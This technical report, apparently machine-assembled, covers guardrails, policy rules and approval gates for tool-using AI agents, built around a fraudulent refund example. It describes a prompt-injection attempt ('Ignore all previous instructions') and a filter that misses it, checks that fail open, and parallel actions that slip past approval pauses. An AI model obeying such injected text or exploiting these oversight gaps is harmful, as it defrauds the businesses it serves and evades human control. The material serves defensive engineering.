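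In the C# edition of Microsoft's framework, function middleware works only with agents that use `FunctionInvokingChatClient` to run their tools. The ADK has a plugin that signs each stored tool call with a secret key and blocks any call whose signature doesn't match. The plugin does not check tools that run as steps of a fixed workflow.

A check inside the tool avoids most of these gaps. If the first line of `issue_refund` calls `refund_allowed`, no agent can use the tool without passing the check, whatever framework it runs on. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect in workflows where one agent manages others. Google points out that a tool in the ADK also receives a context from the developer, separate from the model's arguments. The tool can therefore compare the order's owner with the logged-in customer, and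 the model can't change which customer the context identifies.

A hook may not have enough information to make the same decision as a check inside the tool. If the refund tool took only an order number and worked out the amount itself, a hook that runs before the call would have no amount to check. But hooks are still necessary for tools that the developer can't edit, such as those on another company's MCP server. An agent that has a shell and the payment provider's password can also bypass a check inside `issue_refund` by requesting a refund without the tool. To prevent this, the developer has to withhold the password or restrict what it permits.

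### When the check itself breaks

If the database that `refund_allowed` reads is unavailable and the Claude SDK hook crashes as a result, the crash does not block the refund. On most events, the SDK sends the application a warning and lets the action continue. For `PreToolUse`, the call goes on to the normal permission rules, so the refund runs unchecked if the developer has already approved `issue_refund` there.

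If the database hangs instead of returning an error, the SDK waits for the hook (600 seconds by default) and then blocks the call. One outage can therefore let some refunds through and block others, depending on whether the database returns an error or hangs.

Developers can also make a hook crash block the call by setting `onFailure` to `"block"` in TypeScript or `on_failure` in Python. This requires version 0.3.317 of the TypeScript SDK or 0.2.177 of the Python SDK. If the installed version of Claude Code doesn't support the setting, the agent won't start, which is safer than running without the protection. The setting has no effect if the hook catches the error itself and returns `{}`, because the SDK treats that as a successful run that doesn't block the call. If a hook fails after the tool has run, the setting can only report the failure to the model.

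Two OpenAI products have opposite defaults for a check that can't run. In the Agents SDK, an input or output guardrail that crashes raises a `GuardrailExecutionError`, which stops the run. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library has ready-made checks for things like personal data and attempts to trick the model. As of February 2026, a check in that library counts as passed if it can't run. OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives the example of an invalid model name, so a misspelled name would let every message pass the check.

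OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe", though in this report's terms it fails open. Developers can set `raise_guardrail_errors` to true to make the library raise an error when a check breaks. When a check works and finds a violation, the library raises an exception by default, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*.

Stopping the run is not always safe either. OpenAI's example of recovering from a crashed input guardrail in the Agents SDK restarts the run from the original message. The guardrail in the example runs in parallel with the agent, so the agent may have called tools before the crash. If it called `issue_refund`, the new run could request the refund again. An idempotency key would prevent a duplicate refund only if both runs sent the same key, so the developer would have to derive it from the order instead of generating a new one for each run.

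In the ADK for Python, an exception in a plugin reaches the developer's program as a `RuntimeError`, so the request fails instead of continuing unchecked. But the ADK only logs errors raised inside the two callbacks that report failed agents and failed runs. LangChain's and Microsoft's guardrail guides don't specify what happens when a check crashes. A developer can find out in a few minutes by making the check raise an error and then requesting a refund in a test account.

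The table compares five of the frameworks.

| Framework | Before a tool call | After a tool call | On the final output | Approval gate | If the check breaks | Paths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Allow, reject with a message, or stop the run | Replace the result or stop the run | Stop the run | Yes | A crashed input or output guardrail stops the run | Hosted tools, built-in tools, handoffs, agents used as tools |
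| Claude Agent SDK | Allow, deny, ask, defer or edit | Add to the result or replace it | Stop hook | Yes | A crash lets the call go on to the permission rules unless `onFailure` is `"block"`; a timeout blocks it | Tools outside the matcher, such as files written through Bash |
| LangChain | Middleware around the call | Middleware around the call | Replace the answer | Yes | Not specified in the guide | With default settings, the personal-data check skips replies and tool results |
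| Google ADK | Edit the arguments or skip the tool | Replace the result | Change each model reply, or add to the answer at the end | Yes | An error in a plugin reaches the program as an exception | A callback misses other agents; the after-tool callback misses failed calls |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Edit the call or end the tool loop | Replace the result | Replace the answer | Yes | Not specified in the guide | In C#, agents without `FunctionInvokingChatClient` |

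These details change often. The version number of OpenAI's Python SDK still starts with zero, which according to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* means that the SDK is evolving rapidly and that a new minor version can break existing programs. A developer who relies on one of these behaviours should pin the version and retest the check after each upgrade.

### What the developer still has to write

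The ready-made checks detect general problems such as personal data or harmful content, so the developer has to write any checks for the shop's own rules.

Even short checks are easy to get wrong, and some of the vendors' own examples contain mistakes. A guardrail in one OpenAI guide is supposed to stop customers from asking a support agent to do their maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it blocks every message except homework. OpenAI's other guide has the same example with the correct condition. Google's example database tool should accept only read-only queries when its `select_only` setting is on, but the Java version applies that restriction only when the setting is off.

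Other examples work as written but would make poor checks in production. LangChain's keyword filter checks only the first message of a conversation, so a banned word in a later message passes. Another LangChain example uses a model to judge whether a reply is "SAFE" or "UNSAFE", but the code blocks the reply only if the judge's answer contains "UNSAFE". If the judge returns an empty or undecided answer, the reply is sent. The code has to check that the whole answer is "SAFE", because checking only that it contains "SAFE" would also accept "UNSAFE".

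Checks can also reject harmless text. Microsoft's Python example blocks any message that contains "bad", including a customer's message about a bad headphone cable. OpenAI's example of a tool guardrail looks for secret keys by searching for "sk-", which also occurs in "desk-lamp". LangChain's pattern for such keys requires 32 letters or digits directly after "sk-", so it doesn't match "desk-lamp", but it misses a key with another hyphen near the start.

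Developers would catch many of these faults by testing each check with one request that should pass and one that should not, and the homework guardrail would have failed both tests.

The frameworks also leave the developer to check whether an action had its effect. A hook that runs after `issue_refund` receives only the tool's response, so to confirm that the refund went through, the developer has to write a query to the payment provider and run it from the hook or the tool itself.

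A check that runs after a tool call may be skipped when the tool fails, which is when it is most needed. In the ADK, the callback after a tool call runs only if the tool succeeded. If the tool raises a timeout error, the ADK runs a separate error callback instead, so the developer has to put the check in both.

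## Rules that decide whether an action may run

A rule in ordinary code gives the same answer however the customer words the request. If a developer instead put the shop's refund policy in the model's instructions, the model would not always follow it. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes an internal test with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, in which the policy violation rate was 26.67% with written safety instructions alone.

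To apply such a rule, a program collects the proposed call and the facts it needs about the world, then evaluates a condition on them. Depending on the result, it allows the call, denies it, asks a person, or sends the model an explanation so that the model can revise the call. For a refund of *x* on order *n*, requested by the logged-in customer *c*, the shop's precondition is:

*P(S)* = *n* exists **and** *buyer(n)* = *c* **and** *days since delivery(n)* ≤ 30 **and** *refunds(n)* = 0 **and** 0 < *x* ≤ *price(n)*

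The table applies it to two refunds on the broken headphones.

| Condition | Order 4471 in the database | Refund of $149 | Refund of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order exists and belongs to the customer | Yes | True | True |
| It arrived within the last 30 days | Nine days ago | True | True |
| It has no earlier refund | None | True | True |
| The amount is above zero and within the price | $149 | True | False |
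| *P(S)* | | **Allow** | **Deny** |

The values in the second column have to come from the shop's database. If a developer adds an `order_total` argument to the refund tool to save a query, the model supplies both numbers in the comparison. If a customer then writes that the headphones cost $10,000, the model may enter $10,000 as both the total and the refund, and the rule will allow it.

The result of an earlier `lookup_order` call is better evidence, but it can be out of date if a colleague has since refunded the order. It is safest to evaluate *P(S)* in the same database transaction that reserves the refund. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both be checked before either refund is recorded, and both would run.

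### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give developers a small language for such rules. The refund rule could look like this:

```
rule @stop_bad_refund
trigger IssueRefund
check
    !refund_allowed
enforce
    stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a request for a refund. The check calls a Python function the developer writes, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the check is true, the enforcement step runs. Besides `stop`, a rule can ask the user to confirm, send the violation back to the model for a new plan, or run an action the developer chose in advance.

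The check describes a violation, so it has to be the negation of *P(S)*. This is easy to get wrong when a rule has several conditions, because AgentSpec enforces a rule only if all its conditions are true. A developer who lists `!belongs_to_customer` and `!within_price` in one rule will stop only refunds that break both requirements, so a $10,000 refund to the right customer would go through. Each requirement needs its own rule, or a single function has to combine them.

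Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents in three domains, but only the robot tests included a comparison without rules. They already knew the dangers when they wrote or adapted the rules, so the results show how well rules work against known risks.

- **Code.** The researchers gave an agent 750 risky programming requests. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 that the rules let through, 58 came from two categories in which the agent had not written the requested fault.
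- **Robot tasks.** Without rules, the agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With rules it completed none in any of the ten categories.
- **Driving.** The rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios.

Evaluating a rule took about 3 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs averaged 25 seconds. Asking a person or a model takes longer.

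### ToolGate: contracts for tools

A rule in AgentSpec can cover any event. *ToolGate* instead gives every tool a contract and keeps a separate store of facts that the agent may rely on. The published algorithm works as follows:

1. When the model needs a tool, a search finds up to ten candidates.
2. The program skips any candidate whose precondition is false given the facts in the store.
3. It generates the arguments and runs the tool.
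4. It tests the result against the tool's postcondition. A result that passes goes into the store and back to the model. If the result fails, the program discards it and tries the next candidate.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns the temperature and "sunny", but the postcondition also requires humidity, so the program rejects the result and calls a second weather service. The first result would have answered the question, so this is a false reject, though it adds only one service call.

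The same procedure would be dangerous for refunds. If `issue_refund` paid the customer but returned an incomplete receipt, the program would discard the receipt and could try another refund tool. The algorithm also tests the precondition before it generates the arguments, so it could compare the refund amount with the price only if the amount was already in the store. But the paper's count of rejected calls includes invented argument values among the precondition failures, so the actual program may check more than the algorithm shows.

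ToolGate was tested with four models against five other methods for planning tool calls. The tests used ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 web APIs, and three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, which runs real MCP servers. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 85.5%, 93.0% and 91.8% of tasks in the three parts of ToolBench, compared with 82.8%, 90.5% and 88.5% for ToolChain*, the next-best method. On MCP-Universe, ToolGate averaged 57.0% and ToolChain* 51.5%, but the task groups are small. ToolGate's lead in financial analysis was two tasks out of 40.

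Tests with parts of the contracts switched off are more informative. They show that checking results mattered more than checking preconditions:

| GPT-5.2 on MCP-Universe | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full ToolGate | 57.0% |
| Without preconditions | 52.5% |
| Without postconditions | 46.2% |
| Without either | 37.6% |

ToolGate's contracts rejected 29.4% of tool requests on MCP-Universe. The most common faults were invented values (8.4% of all requests) and empty results (6.3%). An empty result often arrives with a success code, so an agent without the check may carry on as if it had found something. ToolGate also cut the average number of tool-calling steps on ToolBench with GPT-5.2 from 6.78 to 4.21. The paper doesn't report monetary cost. It also gives no rate of false rejects, so some of the rejected calls may have been harmless.

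### JevAct: code for records, questions for conversations

Some conditions depend on what the customer said, which ordinary code can't reliably determine. For example, a policy might require the agent to list the details of a refund and wait for the customer to confirm them. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which uses code to check facts in the records and a model to check facts in the conversation.

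Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the written policy. For each tool that changes data, it writes a Python function that looks for violations in earlier tool results, a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user explicitly confirmed a cancellation, and a logical rule that combines the answers. The rule is necessary because a policy may allow an action when any one of several conditions is true. The airline in the tests, for example, allows a cancellation if the customer booked within 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class or insurance covers the reason.

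When the agent proposes a change, the Python function runs first. Then Kev, an open-source decision model, returns a probability for each fixed answer to the questions. Decision models take little compute because they don't generate text. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. If the code finds a violation or the rule fails, JevAct discards the proposal and returns the reasons to the agent.

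A second check runs when the agent tries to give up, either by transferring the user to a person or by saying that nothing more can be done. Kev compares the conversation with a checklist of troubleshooting steps, and JevAct sends back any required step that the agent has not tried.

The paper compares each agent with and without JevAct over three runs per task. Two of the benchmarks, Telecom and Airline, simulate customer service under a written policy. BFCL tests tool calls and has no such policy, so JevAct used two generic checks there.

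| Benchmark | Agents | Solved in all three runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, 114 tasks | 8 | 8 improved | 8 improved |
| Airline, 50 tasks | 6 | 4 improved, 2 declined | 4 improved, 1 unchanged, 1 declined |
| BFCL, 800 tasks | 9 | 9 improved | 4 improved, 5 declined |

On Telecom, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 16.9 percentage points on average. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6, from 39.5% to 80.7%.

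The agents' main fault on Telecom was giving up too early. The checklist targets this fault, and its feedback gives the agent a specific next step. This probably explains why every agent improved, although the study did not test the checklist separately.

On Airline the checklist was switched off, because in earlier tests it had rejected 26% of the hand-offs in tasks that the agent had otherwise solved. The remaining check, on data changes, had less to correct and sent back only 0.08 proposals per run for Opus 4.6 and 0.03 for Qwen3.8-27B. It also missed many errors. Of 101 wrong calls in a labelled set, 42 passed all of the compiled questions, because the questions described the airline's policy and not what the user wanted. With only 50 tasks, one extra success or failure moves a score by two points, so some of the mixed results may be due to chance.

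The Telecom gain also depends on which model simulates the customer. When gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4.1, the model used in the main tests, the gain disappeared. The share of tasks solved in all three runs changed by −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

A smaller experiment on Airline tested the parts of the check separately, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run per task. The success rate was 50% without JevAct, 57.1% with only the questions, 68% with only the code, and 72% with the full check. Objecting once to every change, right or wrong, left the rate at 50%, so GPT-4.1's improvement depended on accurate objections. But for gpt-oss-120b, asking the model to reconsider every change helped as much as the full check.

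With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kev cost an estimated $0.0017 per Airline task, compared with $0.0231 when GPT-4.1 also answered the questions. The agent's own tokens can cost much more than the check. On Telecom, GPT-4.1 read about 37,000 (28%) more tokens per run with JevAct, which adds about seven cents at the listed price. The true figure is higher because the logs omit the proposals that JevAct discarded.

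### Google's refund demonstration

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026), which Google published in August 2026, gives a worked example of the refund problem. A customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000. The design has three layers of protection: the agent signs each database write with a secret key, a sandbox runs any code that the agent generates, and a gateway checks messages and database updates against fixed rules.

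The signature proves which agent requested a write and reveals later tampering. It doesn't show that the refund is correct, since an agent tricked by a customer would sign the $10,000 refund with a valid key. The gateway therefore has to enforce the refund limit.

The gateway code in the post blocks any update to the orders table that does not contain the text "149.00". This stops the $10,000 refund, but because the code never looks up the order's price, it would also stop a legitimate $300 refund on another order. An update that sets the refund to 9149.00 would pass, because that number contains "149.00".

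The gateway's filter for incoming messages misses the attack in the post. It searches for "ignore previous instructions" and "10,000.00", but the customer writes "Ignore all previous instructions" and "$10,000". The agent would receive the message, and only the rule on database updates would prevent the payment. However a customer phrases the demand, the resulting refund has an amount that code can compare with the price. Saboo and Dong report no measurements, but they recommend testing the rules automatically after every change. A test with a second order would have exposed the fixed price.

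### Policy engines beside the framework

A policy engine keeps the rules in separate files, so a security team can change them without editing the agent. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source example with adapters for more than 20 frameworks and was in public preview as of April 2026. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes one of these integrations, in which a policy can also guide the agent instead of blocking it.

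According to Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, the engine goes through the rules in order of priority and applies the first one whose condition is true. Each condition compares one field with a fixed value. A rule can therefore deny every call to a certain tool, but it can't compare a refund with the price of its order. The developer's code has to evaluate *P(S)* first and pass the result to the engine as a field:

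```yaml
rules:
  - name: deny-bad-refund
    condition:
      field: refund_allowed
      operator: eq
      value: false
    action: deny
defaults:
  action: allow
```

If the order database is down and the code leaves out `refund_allowed`, the condition counts as false under the specification, so no rule denies the refund and the file's default allows it. It is safer to write a rule that allows a refund only when `refund_allowed` is true and to set the default to `deny`. Every other tool will then need a rule that allows it.

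Developers can also connect an external engine that uses a policy language such as Rego or Cedar. The specification contradicts itself on what happens when an engine fails. One part requires the toolkit to deny an action if it can't communicate with the engine. Another requires it to skip an engine that returns an error and to apply the default if all engines fail. As with hooks, developers can simulate an outage to see which rule a given version follows.

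Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy, even though the dashboard may show the agent as "governed". Microsoft also describes a typo in a policy file that silently disables every deny rule. The engine itself adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per decision, so speed is rarely a reason to leave it out.

### Who writes the rules and how they go wrong

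Someone has to turn the policy into conditions, but a large benchmark needs relatively few rules. Wang and colleagues used 25 rules for the 750 coding requests and 12 for 250 robot tasks. One rule about pouring liquids stopped 96 of the robot tasks.

A model can write a first draft of the rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules from a few examples, and these caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow. For instance, they protected the configuration files in o1's examples but not similar files elsewhere. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring and would have stopped the robot from watering a plant. The paper reports 95.56% precision for the robot rules but also describes that figure as the share of risky cases they stopped, so the rate of false rejects is unclear.

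Wording the request to the model carefully can prevent some mistakes. In an example from *Think Before You Act*, a phone user may need roaming. Under an early version of the checklist, the step was settled if the user was not travelling, and conversations in which nobody had asked about travel passed. The compiler is now instructed that a condition nobody has discussed is not ruled out, so the checklist includes a question about travel.

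JevAct also tests its generated code on old conversations. It shows Claude up to 16 calls that the code rejected, and Claude corrects any mistakes in the code. One kind of mistake was treating the message "Error: User not found" as a customer's record. On tasks held out from this process, the corrections reduced the share of correct calls that the code rejected from 11.3% to 1.4%.

But the repair uses only rejected calls, so it can't find violations that the code missed. Another step removes any question that fails on more than 10% of old calls, on the assumption that real violations are rare. If the old agent often skipped a required confirmation, this step would delete the question meant to detect the omission. A developer should therefore also test the rules on calls known to be wrong, including some for each sentence of the policy.

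Even a perfect translation of the policy leaves out the customer's request. If a customer asks for $20 back on a damaged case and the agent refunds $149, *P(S)* is still true. Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform partly addresses this problem. Its policy engine checks proposed calls against the user's intent as well as plain-language rules, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

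### Rules about several calls

An agent can do harm through a series of calls that are each allowed. In Microsoft's example, an agent is allowed to read a database and send Slack messages, so it can post the customer list in a public channel. As of April 2026, the toolkit checked each call separately and could not detect such a series.

A rule can often handle a sequence of calls by checking the effects or records of earlier ones. If the agent tries to refund $74.50 for the headphones twice, *P(S)* stops the second refund because the database already shows a refund. AgentSpec's conditions can read the whole history of the run, and JevAct's code can read all earlier tool results. A developer could therefore forbid Slack messages after the agent has read customer data. That rule would also block harmless messages, unless the program can identify the data in each message.

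Sequences of actions are harder to control when several agents share the work, since each agent may see only its own calls. Microsoft (May 2026) described limits that apply jointly to all the agents in a workflow. It also showed agents declaring the actions they plan to take, such as a transfer of at most $1,000. A declared plan helps catch an agent that later departs from it, but someone still has to judge whether the plan is acceptable.

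### Legitimate work refused

Rules also stop correct actions. AgentSpec reduced the share of safe robot tasks completed from 58.62% to 54.26%, so the agent lost about one in 13 of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. In the coding tests, the researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and found that 58 were harmless.

JevAct limits this damage by rejecting at most two proposed changes in a row, after which the agent's next proposal runs without a check. A mistaken rule can't block the agent forever, but an agent that keeps trying can get a forbidden refund through on its third attempt. Monetary limits that code can verify from the database should have no such exception.

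Other refusals call for judgment. A customer who spent a month in hospital may ask for a refund on day 31, and the shop may well want to pay. *P(S)* is false, and no revision by the model can change the delivery date. The rule could send such cases to an employee while still denying outright any refund above the price.

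## Pausing for a person's approval

An employee may not look at the day-31 refund until the next morning. The framework therefore needs an approval gate, a mechanism that stops the run, stores it and continues it when the decision arrives.

### How a run stops and continues

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer adds a gate to a tool by setting `needsApproval` to true, or to a function that decides from the arguments, for example whether a refund exceeds $100. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes what happens when the model requests such a tool:

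1. Just before the tool would run, the SDK evaluates the approval rule.
2. If the call needs approval and nobody has decided on it yet, the SDK records the request instead of running the tool.
3. At the end of that turn, the run pauses and returns the pending requests and its own state to the application. The application can save the state in a database and shut down.
4. An employee decides, and the application marks the request as approved or rejected. A rejection can include a message for the model.
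5. The application passes the state back to the SDK, which continues the same run.

The application can also approve a tool for the rest of the run. This is risky for `issue_refund`, because an employee who approves a $20 refund this way also approves any larger one that follows.

In LangGraph, the developer writes the pause into the code of a node, which is one step of the graph:

```python
def refund_node(state):
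    send_email(state["customer"], "We are reviewing your refund.")
    approved = interrupt("Refund $149 on order 4471?")
    if approved:
        issue_refund(4471, 14900)
```

According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, `interrupt()` raises an exception that stops the node. LangGraph saves the graph's state, passes the question for the person to the application and waits indefinitely. When the application sends back the answer, LangGraph runs the whole node again from its first line, and this time `interrupt()` returns the answer. If the node emails a customer before the pause, the customer receives the email twice. To avoid this, the developer can move the email below the pause or into its own node.

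In this code, the refund also goes through if the application returns the text "no", because Python treats any non-empty text as true. Since version 1.2.12, developers can attach a typed schema that makes LangGraph validate the answer. They should also avoid wrapping `interrupt()` in code that catches every exception, because it would also catch the pause and let the node continue without a decision.

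### An email sent while the refund waits

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out four things that a user expects from these controls:

- No action that needs approval runs during the pause.
- A rejected action never runs.
- An approved action runs only once, even if the framework repeats a step.
- Nothing more happens after the user sees that the run has been cancelled or has timed out.

Khan tested six frameworks against these expectations with small scripted workflows and no model. Each action wrote a line to a log, which showed when it ran and how often.

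| Framework and version | Parallel action ran during the pause | Action repeated on resume | Action finished after cancellation | Action finished after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
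| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate before execution | Not tested | Yes, on a worker thread | The error appeared only after the action had finished |

CrewAI's built-in human review asks for feedback only after a tool has run, so it can't prevent a refund.

In the other five implementations, a pause stopped one branch of the work but not actions running in parallel. Suppose the model calls `issue_refund` and `send_email` in the same turn, and only the refund needs approval. The SDK holds the refund but sends the email, which tells the customer that $149 is on its way. If an employee then rejects the refund, the customer has already been promised in writing money that the shop will not send.

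The email goes out before the run returns control to the application, so even an immediate rejection of the refund would come too late to stop the email.

Khan ran 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions run despite a pause. Each workflow had one approval gate and one to three actions. LangGraph runs a graph in steps. Nodes in the same step run in parallel, and the next step starts when they have all finished.

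| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| Downstream of the gate | 0 of 363 |

The gate therefore held every action placed behind it. The problem arises when a developer assumes that it also holds actions outside it. Khan calls this a mismatch between what the controls' names imply and what they do, and leaves it to the maintainers to say whether it is a bug. A reply in the LangChain forum thread *Interrupt parallel branch execution* suggests that LangGraph's behaviour is deliberate. It explains that `interrupt()` pauses one branch without cancelling the others, and that LangGraph's code explicitly excludes interrupts from the logic that stops parallel branches after a failure.

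Developers can prevent the premature email without changing the framework. In a fixed graph, they can place `send_email` after the refund. When the model chooses the calls, they can require approval for both tools or limit the agent to one call per turn. To test the fix, they can use a scripted model that requests both tools at once, then check the outbox before answering the approval request.

### How often models combine the calls

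The scripted tests show what the frameworks allow, but a model still has to request the calls together. Khan gave five models ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two read-only ones, and ran every task 100 times. The table shows how often the models requested a read-only tool in the same turn as the consequential one, out of the runs in which they used the consequential tool. For the last three models, it gives results from a second test, because the service Khan first used appeared to suppress parallel calls.

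| Model | Combined the calls |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4-flash | 0% |

The averages don't show how much the results varied between tasks. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75% of runs on a cleanup task and in none of the runs on a transfer task.

These rates don't measure how often harm would occur. If only the consequential tool needs approval, the framework holds that call and runs a harmless lookup. Khan also connected four live models to a LangGraph workflow, and the consequential action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. That workflow placed the action on a branch beside the approval gate, so the action ran whenever the model combined the calls. The experiment confirms the scheduling problem but does not show that a tool with its own gate would run early.

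The pattern did not appear on ordinary customer-service tasks. Khan recorded 431 tool-calling turns by GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates retail and airline support. In 71 of those turns the model requested a change to data, and none of the 71 also included a lookup. The models mostly gathered information first and then acted one step at a time.

Two changes in the same turn are more dangerous, since one may run while the other waits for approval. GPT-4o made 52 turns that requested a change, and 9 of them requested more than one. Claude never requested more than one in a turn. On five tasks chosen because they needed two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. A refund with a confirmation email resembles these tasks, except that the email should depend on the refund's result. A careful model would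 wait for that result before requesting the email, but developers should not rely on the model to do so.

Public bug reports provide little evidence of how often this happens. Khan found 13 direct reports of failed pauses, resumes or cancellations in the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. None described an action that ran while someone was deciding, although users may not notice when this happens or may blame the tool.

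### Actions repeated on resume

The duplicate email in `refund_node` is a small nuisance, but a node that issues a $74.50 refund before asking about a goodwill credit could pay the refund twice. The Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph both repeated such actions in Khan's tests. OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks avoided this by saving completed results with the paused run, and LlamaIndex avoided it by restoring a record of which steps had finished.

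LangChain documents the restart and tells developers to put side effects after the pause or make them safe to repeat. A developer in the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* asked for a supported way to detect a resume, so that a node could do its preparation only once. They had found an internal flag, but it also changes when LangGraph retries a node after an error.

After a restart, LangGraph can also attach an answer to the wrong question. If a node contains two questions, LangGraph matches the answers to them in sequence. Suppose the employee approves a refund, and on the next run the node skips that question because the order's record has changed. LangGraph then applies the "yes" to the next question, which might be about the credit. Developers can avoid this by putting only one question in each node. When parallel nodes pause together, the application can match each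 answer to its question by an identifier.

Khan also tested Temporal, a separate system for long-running workflows that records the result of each completed action. Temporal did not repeat completed actions, even when it replayed a run's whole history. It did run a parallel action during a pause, but its documentation does not suggest that a pause stops parallel actions. Moving an agent to such a system would prevent the repeated refund but not the premature email.

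### Actions that finish after cancellation

Suppose an employee presses "stop" while `issue_refund` is waiting for the payment provider. If the tool runs on a worker thread, so that a slow function doesn't hold up the rest of the program, the framework can stop waiting for the thread but can't stop the thread itself. The screen shows the run as cancelled, but the refund goes through a second later. An employee who trusts the screen may then refund the customer again by hand.

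Khan tested asynchronous tools in three Python frameworks, and they stopped properly when cancelled in all three. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous tools kept running, because JavaScript cannot interrupt an asynchronous operation once it has started. Whether a tool is safe to cancel can therefore depend on the program running it.

The frameworks differed more in how they handled timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in limit for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, and the action finished after that deadline. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had finished. OpenAI's SDK did not allow a timeout on a synchronous tool, which is inconvenient but warns the developer before any money is transferred.

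Even a cancellation that works correctly can't recall a request that the provider has already received, so the application should show the status of a cancelled or timed-out refund as unknown until it has checked with the provider.

### Fixes and an external gate

By July 2026, LangGraph's maintainers had fixed some related faults. According to Khan, they merged a partial fix for resuming single interrupts and closed three bugs about parallel interrupts in January. A maintainer's request for a more general fix, covering nodes with several pending interrupts, was still open. Khan also reported that a crash while LangGraph saves its state can make it repeat a completed action. Several developers reproduced this fault, and three proposed changes would address it. LangChain's guide, updated for version 1.2.12, still describes the restart from the beginning of the node.

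Khan proposes a gate outside the framework, called SoundGate, that works with any of them. Each tool sends it a request before acting, with an identifier for the run and another for the action. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If it has already released this action, refuse the duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
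5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool contacts the payment provider only after SoundGate releases the action. Routing each tool through SoundGate eliminated the late and repeated actions in all the frameworks that had shown them, and made parallel actions wait for a decision. In 20 τ-bench retail conversations with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

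SoundGate's rules don't depend on whether the run is paused, so it holds `send_email` only if the developer has marked the tool as needing approval. OpenAI's SDK would also hold it if the developer marked the tool there. SoundGate's main advantage is that it stops duplicate and late requests, which the framework's own settings may not prevent.

SoundGate also guarantees at most one release, but not that the refund succeeds. If the tool crashes after the release but before it contacts the provider, SoundGate rejects the retry as a duplicate and the customer gets no refund. The application has to check what happened before it authorises a new attempt.

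All of this works only if every action passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool acts without approval. Khan's stricter setup uses the operating system to block all network connections from the tools except the one to SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails visibly. This works for refunds and emails, which need the network, but changes to shared files require separate restrictions.

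### Whether people notice a bad request

A gate that holds every refund is of little use if the employee approves all of them. Evidence on how people review agents' requests comes mainly from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

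Even a careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. Testing reviewers with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring.

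| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's automatic classifier | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Stopped by the testers but not the classifier | 6 |

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it. But even 17% is very low, so showing people fewer requests would probably not be enough.

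The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to support replacing the prompts with its classifier. An employee comparing a refund with a price may do better than a tester reading shell commands. But the gap is so large that a shop should test its own reviewers before relying on them, for example by mixing a few clearly wrong refunds into a training queue.

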